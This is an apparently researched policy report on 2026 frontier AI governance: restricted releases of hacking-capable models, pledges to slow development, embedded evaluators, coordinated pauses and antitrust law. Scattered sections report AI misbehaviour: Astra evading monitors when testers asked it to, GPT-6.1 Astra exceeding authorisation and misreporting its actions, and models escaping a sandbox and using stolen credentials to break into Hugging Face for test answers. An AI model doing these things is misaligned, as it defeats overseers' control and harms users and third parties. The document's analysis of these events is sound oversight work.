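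OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) argued that its safeguards were now good enough to release the model. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6. Other defences, including classifiers and reviews of suspicious accounts, had to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also monitored the model for harmful actions that no user had asked for, but its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that this had become harder. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but it had to judge for itself whether the safeguards were sufficient, and it had an interest in releasing the product.

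OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. Paying customers would get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A small group of testers got the model's most advanced hacking abilities first.

On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 had roughly matched Mythos Preview, and Astra was well ahead of GPT-5.6. So within five months of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, a model considerably better at hacking was going on general sale. Anthropic's example did not lead other developers to adopt a level of ability above which they would keep a model from the public.

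### Which practice spread

| Model | Start of the wait | General release | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos class | 7 April: Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | 9 June, as Fable 5 | 63 days |
| GPT-5.5 | None | About 23 April | None |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June: limited preview at the government's request | 9 July | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August: OpenAI cannot rule out "Critical" | From 3 September | 27 days |

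These waits had different causes and are too few to show a trend, but each ended with the developer putting a powerful model on general sale with refusals and classifiers, and giving a more permissive version to people it had vetted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all adopted some form of this arrangement by the autumn.

It resembles what OpenAI had set up in February more than what Anthropic did in April. On 6 October Anthropic reorganised its own programme into three tiers of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. It had mentioned a coming verification programme in April, so this may not have been imitation either. But if either company followed the other, Anthropic, which had led in restraint, came closer to OpenAI's design than OpenAI did to Anthropic's.

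The arrangement resembles a norm in some ways. Three leading developers practise it, and they have begun to work out what they expect of one another. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic started drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores each jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. In September OpenAI said it was also working with industry partners on a common rating system. Companies that agree on such a scale can at least tell when a competitor's safeguards have failed badly.

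However, only the government has imposed a penalty, and it may not penalize every developer whose model has weak safeguards. The arrangement has also cost developers little so far, because those that follow it can sell their best model to nearly everybody after a few weeks and charge the rest for special access.

### Restricted access as a product

The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described selective access as "the best of both worlds" for the two companies, since they could keep dangerous abilities from criminals and still make money from them. Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) a customer sent it. Two months later, Anthropic charged $10 for the same amount with Mythos 5.

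Google then competed on price as well as safety, promoting its restricted model as an alternative to "large, costly cybersecurity models". Competing over vetted access is probably better for the public than racing to remove safeguards, but it gives each company a reason to admit more customers, and each additional customer is another place the tool could leak from.

Broad safeguards on public models make the restricted ones more valuable. When Google tested its cyber model on Chrome's code, it left out competitors' newest models because their guardrails made them refuse the work. A defender who meets the same refusals has to apply for vetted access or use something weaker. A developer therefore has some commercial reason to delay making its public safeguards more precise, although complaints from ordinary customers give it a reason to act sooner.

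Fable 5's classifiers also blocked some requests that could help someone train a copy of the model on its outputs, a practice called distillation. Such a copy might lack the original's safeguards, so blocking these requests protects the public, but it also protects Anthropic's business. Outsiders can't easily tell how much any one restriction is motivated by safety.

Restricting access gives these companies a new power to choose their customers. In the two months after the Mythos announcement, organisations lobbied Anthropic for access. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had it from the first day, while their smaller competitors had to wait. Just Security expected many organisations to move their systems to the few large providers with early access, which might make those systems safer but would concentrate responsibility among fewer companies.

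*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy research institute IAPS, calls Glasswing a "differential access program", meaning that some users get a capability before others. Any such programme has to leave people out, and Anthropic's choice was defensible because it began with organisations whose software many others depend on, so one repair could protect millions of people. It is harder to defend letting a company with products to sell make that choice alone. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing, but in October Anthropic was still deciding who qualified for its tiers.

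### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction can delay wider access to a model's abilities at most until someone releases an open-weight model with similar abilities, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it or stop users from training away its refusals.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If one of the first were an open-weight model, defenders would have had about eight months from the April announcement to prepare. The time could be shorter if open-weight developers began focusing on security.

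Anthropic could not have given defenders such a long head start on its own. Its lead over OpenAI in public models lasted about two weeks, and if OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without refusals, most of the benefit of withholding Mythos Preview would have been lost. The head start lasted longer because OpenAI also restricted the most dangerous uses, even though it disagreed with Anthropic about keeping the model itself private.

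Glasswing's partners used the time well at first, finding more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Anthropic reported that the slow part was now checking the flaws, telling the people responsible and getting fixes installed. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and volunteer programmers would eventually need such tools, while its programme had reached about 200 organisations. In April it had warned that the whole task might take years.

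In February, OpenAI justified its wider programme partly by saying that other companies would soon offer many capable models, including open-weight ones. If defenders have little time whatever one developer does, it makes sense to equip thousands of them quickly and accept a higher risk of admitting an attacker. Anthropic's narrower approach makes more sense if a single leak would be disastrous, or if a few organisations can repair most of the software that matters.

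Just Security points out that a model that finds software flaws can help repair them almost as readily as exploit them, so early access gives defenders a real advantage. Both approaches depend on this, and it may not hold for other dangerous subjects. In biology, a few months' notice would be worth much less, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than updating a browser.

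## Pledges to slow AI development and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, July to December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI kept training stronger models while they restricted access to Mythos Preview and Astra. In the second half of 2026, people at both companies began to argue that development itself should slow down, but that it was too risky for any company to slow down alone. A chief executive who holds both views can endorse a slower pace without committing to any action.

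### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. They wrote that the world might then need to gain time, but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development.

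The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The absence of such a request probably made it easier for senior people to sign, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

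Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that xAI was the only conspicuous absentee. It also quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that put signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter's wording was too mild. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it as much as experts disagree about AI. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile because it let people sign even if they disagreed about how great the danger was.

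The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped with the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman also said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

Axios called the companies' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, but the signatories' words fit an assurance game equally well. In an assurance game, reliable checks on rivals might be enough to slow everyone down, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma someone also has to penalise the companies that race. The signatories asked for "technical and governance tools", which could mean checks alone or checks backed by penalties.

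### Nine hours on 12 September

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies had to slow the rate at which they made AI more capable. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared a repeat of the Hugging Face incident with more capable models. He thought that within six to 12 months, a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

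Amodei had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 models could deceive people and attack computers, so he believed that even an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's model also assumes that safety research continues during a delay.

By "pacing", Amodei did not mean a halt to training. He meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

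1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
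3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The replies came quickly, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recorded.

| Time (US Eastern) | Who | What he endorsed | What he promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am | Amodei, Anthropic | Slower progress in capabilities | Employee-like access for evaluators |
| About 11 am | Elon Musk, SpaceX (which now runs xAI) | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
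| 12:30 pm | Altman, OpenAI | The need "to pace the frontier" | The same access as Anthropic |
| 7 pm | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction, with details to work out | Nothing |

All four men endorsed slower development, but none specified a pace, a date or a model he would delay. Amodei and Altman made one specific promise, to give evaluators access, but a company can do that without slowing down.

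Altman was probably not imitating Amodei when he endorsed pacing. He had talked about the need for it in July, and he wrote that it had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". In an interview the day before the essay appeared, he also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

The companies were under the same political pressure. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) linked the sudden consensus to an Anthropic researcher who had resigned with a public warning about AI. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and some legislators wanted to act before the House recess. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. The scientists at Asilomar had a similar reason to agree on their own rules.

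However, Altman called the promise about evaluators "a great idea" and said "we will do the same" in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Competitors have rarely admitted so plainly to copying a rival's safety measure.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, adds that the danger often depends as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For example, an evaluator who sees only the model can't tell whether the company monitors it everywhere staff use it.

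Companies also decide what to publish about themselves. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlighted Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Anthropic has delivered most of what it promised. On 15 October, a month after the essay, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings before publication.

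OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot with four organisations:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that it may publicly explain the limits of its access.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
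- Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is helping OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training.

This access is real but more limited than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Von Arx considers talking to employees valuable because they "tell you what you're missing".

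The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also limit what Apollo can publish. Apollo can use something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so it can at least warn readers that something is missing.

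OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These points are reasonable for a pilot. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a later agreement with the White House and did not mention what Altman had said on 12 September.

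Anthropic's example spread, but in a weaker form. METR now works inside both companies, so it is unusually well placed to compare them. Fudenberg and Koh recommend shortening how long one company's progress stays hidden from another. METR's access could help with this, but only if METR can publish enough for rivals to learn from it.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Sixteen days after Altman endorsed a slower pace, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October as a large improvement, especially at tasks done without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more GPT-6 models in the week before the news.

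Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. Those faults are worse together, because a user who leaves a model to work alone relies on its report to find out that it has done something unauthorised. The New York Times reported that the model had missed OpenAI's safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

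Jain had signed the employees' statement in July. The cancellation is good evidence that safety test results could lead OpenAI to cancel a product, but it only partly fits the definition of withholding. OpenAI held back Astra's hacking tools because customers might use them to harm other people, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra would have harmed its own customers first, by doing things they had not allowed and misleading them about it. Even a company with no concern for public safety would have had some reason to cancel it.

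OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem, because it had a weeks-old model to sell instead and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one score, rated the two new models about equal, and both above GPT-6 Astra.

No rival is known to have cancelled or delayed a model because OpenAI did. The faults were specific to one model, so a company whose own model behaved better had no reason to hold it back. A rival could more usefully have copied the standard OpenAI seems to have applied, which is not to release a model that deceives users more than the one it replaces. For that standard to spread, companies would need to use similar tests for deception and publish the results even when they were bad.

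### The White House Accord

The agreement OpenAI cited in November was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. (The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.) Among other measures, the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had accepted deadlines for implementing the Accord. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls, the checks a company runs on itself, are due by 31 January 2027.

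Google and SpaceX, whose leaders had promised nothing on 12 September, therefore made a specific commitment under the Accord, as did Meta and Nvidia. Seventeen days before the signing, Amodei had published an essay asking governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. The essay may have influenced the Accord, but a White House agreement with several companies usually takes longer than 17 days to prepare, so it is safer to credit the government with bringing in the other companies.

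The Accord is voluntary and carries no fines. Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged because it sets no limit on speed. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. David Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at an AI company can publish a critical report, but the company can carry on.

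The words "auditors or evaluators" allow much less than Amodei proposed, because a company could hire an auditor without ever giving them an employee's access. OpenAI's November programme plausibly meets the Accord's standard but falls short of what Altman promised. A weak common standard can bring in companies that would otherwise have done nothing, but it can also give a company an excuse to do less than it promised.

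### Sacks's challenge and Anthropic's waiting period

Late on 12 September David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain) or "an election-season psyop".

It is fair to challenge anyone who says that slowing down is urgent to go first, but a company's refusal doesn't show that it was lying. A company in a prisoner's dilemma can honestly want everyone to slow down and still race. The challenge works better against excuses for waiting, since Altman himself said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation, or for an exemption from competition law, before addressing safety.

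Anthropic gave a partial answer on 30 November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing more generally. For the speed limit, Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

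Anthropic also took two steps of its own, which Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, described. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next. It would also delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general knowledge from a huge quantity of data.)

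The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used, has estimated what such measures would achieve. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median estimates, all very uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous abilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks before AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
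| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay shrinks to two or three days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the model underestimates this delay slightly, but the comparison between the first two rows is still useful. Anthropic can largely make up for one late training run, but a short wait with every new AI model adds up because each one helps to build the next.

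These sacrifices of development time are small, but Anthropic announced them without requiring anything from its rivals. Parekh, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, although they had fallen below their original sale price the week before. A single day's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that markets will punish any company that slows down.

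Amodei expects competitors to copy such measures partly because they compete for staff. He wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he claimed, the other companies "become much more interested" in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the method but worried that candidates might praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, misleading rivals about how much it matters. A larger difficulty, which Amodei admits, is that the method works best for the leading company, and a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

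### Would a slower race protect the leader?

Sacks suspected that the companies wanted rules that would protect them. Karpf (2026) made a related argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. He thought that Amodei's moral concerns could not be reconciled with his interests, and that the industry could not restrain itself. He also pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Altman had just postponed OpenAI's share sale, citing safety work, and Anthropic's shares were trading by late November.

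A common speed limit probably would help the leading company. If every company has to slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead, and a company with billions in revenue can afford audits and safety teams more easily than a new one can. But many worthwhile safety rules also favor the leader, so the objection matters more for deciding who should write the rules than for deciding whether to have any.

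Some of what Amodei asked for also goes against his company's interests. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government's, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits merely because they complied with AI legislation. A company trying to capture its regulators would usually ask for the opposite of both. Mowshowitz, who criticises much else in the essay, strongly agreed with both positions.

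Karpf's complaint still applies to the parts of pacing that no one outside the companies has defined. Under Amodei's plan, a company is to take "adequate time" to make its models safe. Until a regulator or an agreed standard sets how much time is adequate, the company will decide for itself.

### China and the size of the American lead

The most common objection was that China would not slow down. Leavy (2026) made this objection in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. ABC News also listed Trump's opposition among the obstacles to the plan.

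Amodei largely accepts the premise. He wrote that democracies can slow down only as far as the American lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, allows. In his view, the United States can use the time this lead provides to work on safety, but if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them and endanger national security. He also wants to keep the export controls that limit China's supply of advanced chips, which could lengthen the lead.

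The lead that closed-model developers could give up by waiting may be small. On 3 December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. By Lifland's figures, Anthropic's 14-day wait would use up two to four weeks of that lead. A wait of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei wants the law to require, would use up two months of it by the time AI could automate its own research, and more than all of it by the time AI could do most white-collar work.

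That comparison is rough because it uses public models. American companies have stronger ones that they have not released, so the true lead may be longer. Chinese developers would also slow down somewhat if they learn from American models. Anthropic believes they do, and it blocks attempts to train copies. But the figures suggest that a slowdown limited to American companies could gain months rather than years.

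In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that a lead in AI matters as much as Amodei assumes. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors. On that view, companies can slow down more than Amodei allows.

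Lifland, by contrast, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

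Amodei described several agreements that China might accept, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. By late November the United States had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would be useful but would not restrain either country.

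### Did development slow, or only release?

The evidence up to November suggests that development sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate covers the weeks after Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called for slower progress, but it came too early to show any effect of the steps that Anthropic announced on 30 November.

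OpenAI did pause some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic says it delayed the early training of a recent model for security reasons. These pauses were brief and self-imposed, so they look more like fixes for particular problems than an effort to slow development.

Releases slowed a little. OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, that its stricter requirements were delaying releases, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this. But OpenAI still planned to investigate the model's failures and use the same base model for further research, according to Davis (2026), who summarised a Wall Street Journal report.

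How much a delayed release protects the public depends on the kind of danger. If criminals might misuse a model, keeping it inside the company removes most of the risk as long as nobody steals it. If the model deceives people and exceeds its instructions, it can still do both inside the company, where staff may give it more powerful tools and more computing power than any customer would. Apollo warns that such a model might start running copies of itself without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. GPT-6.1 Astra had faults of the second kind, so cancelling its release protected customers but did less about the faults themselves.

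The Hugging Face incident shows that the concern is practical, because withholding a research prototype from the public did not protect Hugging Face from it. Nolan reported that two models took part, one newly released and the other a more capable prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. They found a previously unknown flaw that let them escape their test environment, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face and get the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

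OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it, which went much further than not releasing it. Several outside experts told Fortune that the episode might have crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for requiring safeguards during development. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote.

Developers have good reason to keep some misbehaving models, because researchers need to study deception to prevent it, and Amodei's case for slowing down depends on learning from such models. But a developer can study a model in isolation without using it to write code or build the next model. Mills described staff who feared that their companies' strongest models were too unsafe to release. Those staff had reason to worry about how widely their colleagues were using these models.

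Anthropic's 14-day wait partly addresses this problem by limiting what the company does with a new model before anyone outside has it. A rival could not normally tell whether Anthropic was following such a rule. METR's team in Anthropic's offices might be able to, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment.

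## Agreements to hold back together, and competition law

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its promises when a rival goes ahead without safeguards. In *Coordinated pausing* (September 2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed something like the reverse: when one developer stops because it finds that its model is dangerous, the others stop too. This would reassure a careful developer that its rivals won't use the pause to overtake it. But it could also mean competitors agreeing to supply less, which American courts view with deep suspicion under competition law.

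### How a coordinated pause would work

The scheme has five steps.

1. Developers or outside auditors test every frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already on sale and holds back related research papers.
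3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, protects it from theft, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Participants could not release the weights of frontier models, because they could never restrict access afterwards. Alaga and Schuett want pauses to be rare, but they do not specify how dangerous a model must be to fail or how alike two models must be to count as "similar". Those definitions determine who has to stop, so developers would probably argue about them most.

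Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. But it is easier to agree that a company should stop when its own model fails than when a competitor's does.

### A developer two months behind

Suppose a test shows that developer A's model is dangerously good at hacking, and A pauses for five months. Developer B is two months behind. If B pauses too, it will still be two months behind when they both resume, but if B carries on, it will be three months ahead when A resumes.

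B's model has not failed a test, so B can say that its design is different or its safeguards are better. Anthropic took a similar position in the summer of 2026, days before OpenAI paused some of its work. B may also suspect A of failing its own model on purpose, since a pause for everyone preserves A's lead. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge this risk and suggest running the tests openly and protecting whistleblowers, because several teams would probably have to cooperate to fake a failure.

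How much B could get away with depends on who runs the scheme.

| Version | Who would notice if B carried on | What B would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Perhaps nobody, unless an employee spoke out | Its reputation |
| Contract between developers | Its rivals, if they could see enough | A contractual penalty and its reputation |
| Shared auditor | The auditor, through its access to B's models | Damages for breaking its contract with the auditor |
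| Law | A regulator with powers to investigate | Fines |

In a scheme that relies only on public pressure, B learns from A's published test results that the ability is dangerous and within reach. B decides for itself how long to pause, and Alaga and Schuett expect developers in its position to want to resume before A does.

A contract can penalize B for breaking it, but B can choose to pay the penalty. If B thinks that turning a two-month deficit into a three-month lead is worth $3 billion, a $1 billion penalty won't stop it. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue so that they are large enough to deter a breach.

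A shared auditor would test both companies' models by the same standard, tell B when to stop and decide when each company could resume, so B would no longer make those judgements itself. Alaga and Schuett find this version particularly promising, although B would have to trust one organisation with a decision that could cost it billions. In 2023 they thought that only ARC Evals, now METR, could do the job. METR has since begun working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has announced that it would stop work if METR found a danger at the other.

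Only a law would bind a developer that had never agreed to pause, and it would not bind developers abroad. Alaga and Schuett thought fears of China catching up were exaggerated, partly because Chinese companies then had less incentive to build frontier models. That reason is weaker now. By Raschka's estimate, the American lead in public models was about three months in December 2026, so a five-month pause could erase it.

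B could also obey the pause and still gain from it. If the rules let developers keep improving their methods on smaller models, they could apply those improvements as soon as large training runs resumed. A pause that stops only the largest runs might therefore end with a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves (*per se*), including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Companies that make such an agreement generally can't defend it by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

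A joint delay looks like a limit on output, because customers get new models later than competition would have provided them. In November 2025 Felstead considered how the law might treat each version of coordinated pausing:

- **Public pressure** creates little legal risk, because a developer that truly decides alone has not agreed to anything.
- **A contract** creates considerable risk, because a court could find it illegal in itself.
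- **A shared auditor** falls somewhere in between. One company's failed test would still reduce another's output, but an independent auditor using objective tests would give the companies an argument for the rule of reason.
- **A legal requirement** creates no antitrust problem for the companies that obey it.

Of the three versions that don't need a new law, the safest legally is thus the one that B could most easily ignore.

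Even under the rule of reason, a joint pause might be illegal, because courts weigh effects on competition and may not count safety as one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a business lobby's survey of unnamed competition experts, quotes one who thinks a 1978 Supreme Court decision, *National Society of Professional Engineers*, arguably rules out weighing safety against harm to competition. The Court rejected the argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding to protect the public. Developers might therefore have to show that a pause helped competition, for example by making AI products trustworthy enough for more customers to buy.

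Other kinds of cooperation carry less legal risk. Felstead thinks companies that test one another's models or share reports of safety incidents are unlikely to face serious antitrust problems, provided they don't also exchange release dates or pricing plans. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025. A 1993 law guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to bodies that set technical standards and to contractual joint research, but its protection for joint ventures excludes agreements that restrict the distribution of products.

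Developers can also decide separately to hold back. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each could commit to pausing without discussing it with the others, and could warn them of a danger without mentioning its own plans. OpenAI's old promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival might involve more than a separate decision. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to agree to be assisted, and Felstead thinks a court might then treat this as an agreement to limit output.

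Felstead mainly worries that uncertainty discourages even cooperation that is probably legal, and Lawfare also warns that a perceived legal threat alone can deter cautious companies. In December 2024 the US competition agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can still ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but the department may decline to say what it would do, and even a favourable answer would not stop customers from suing.

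### The waiver request and the lawsuit

When Amodei called for pacing on 12 September 2026, he wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to start giving the public more confidence in its safety, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

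On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, making paid subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents because it describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The subscribers cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake or object to the companies asking Congress for an exemption or for regulation.

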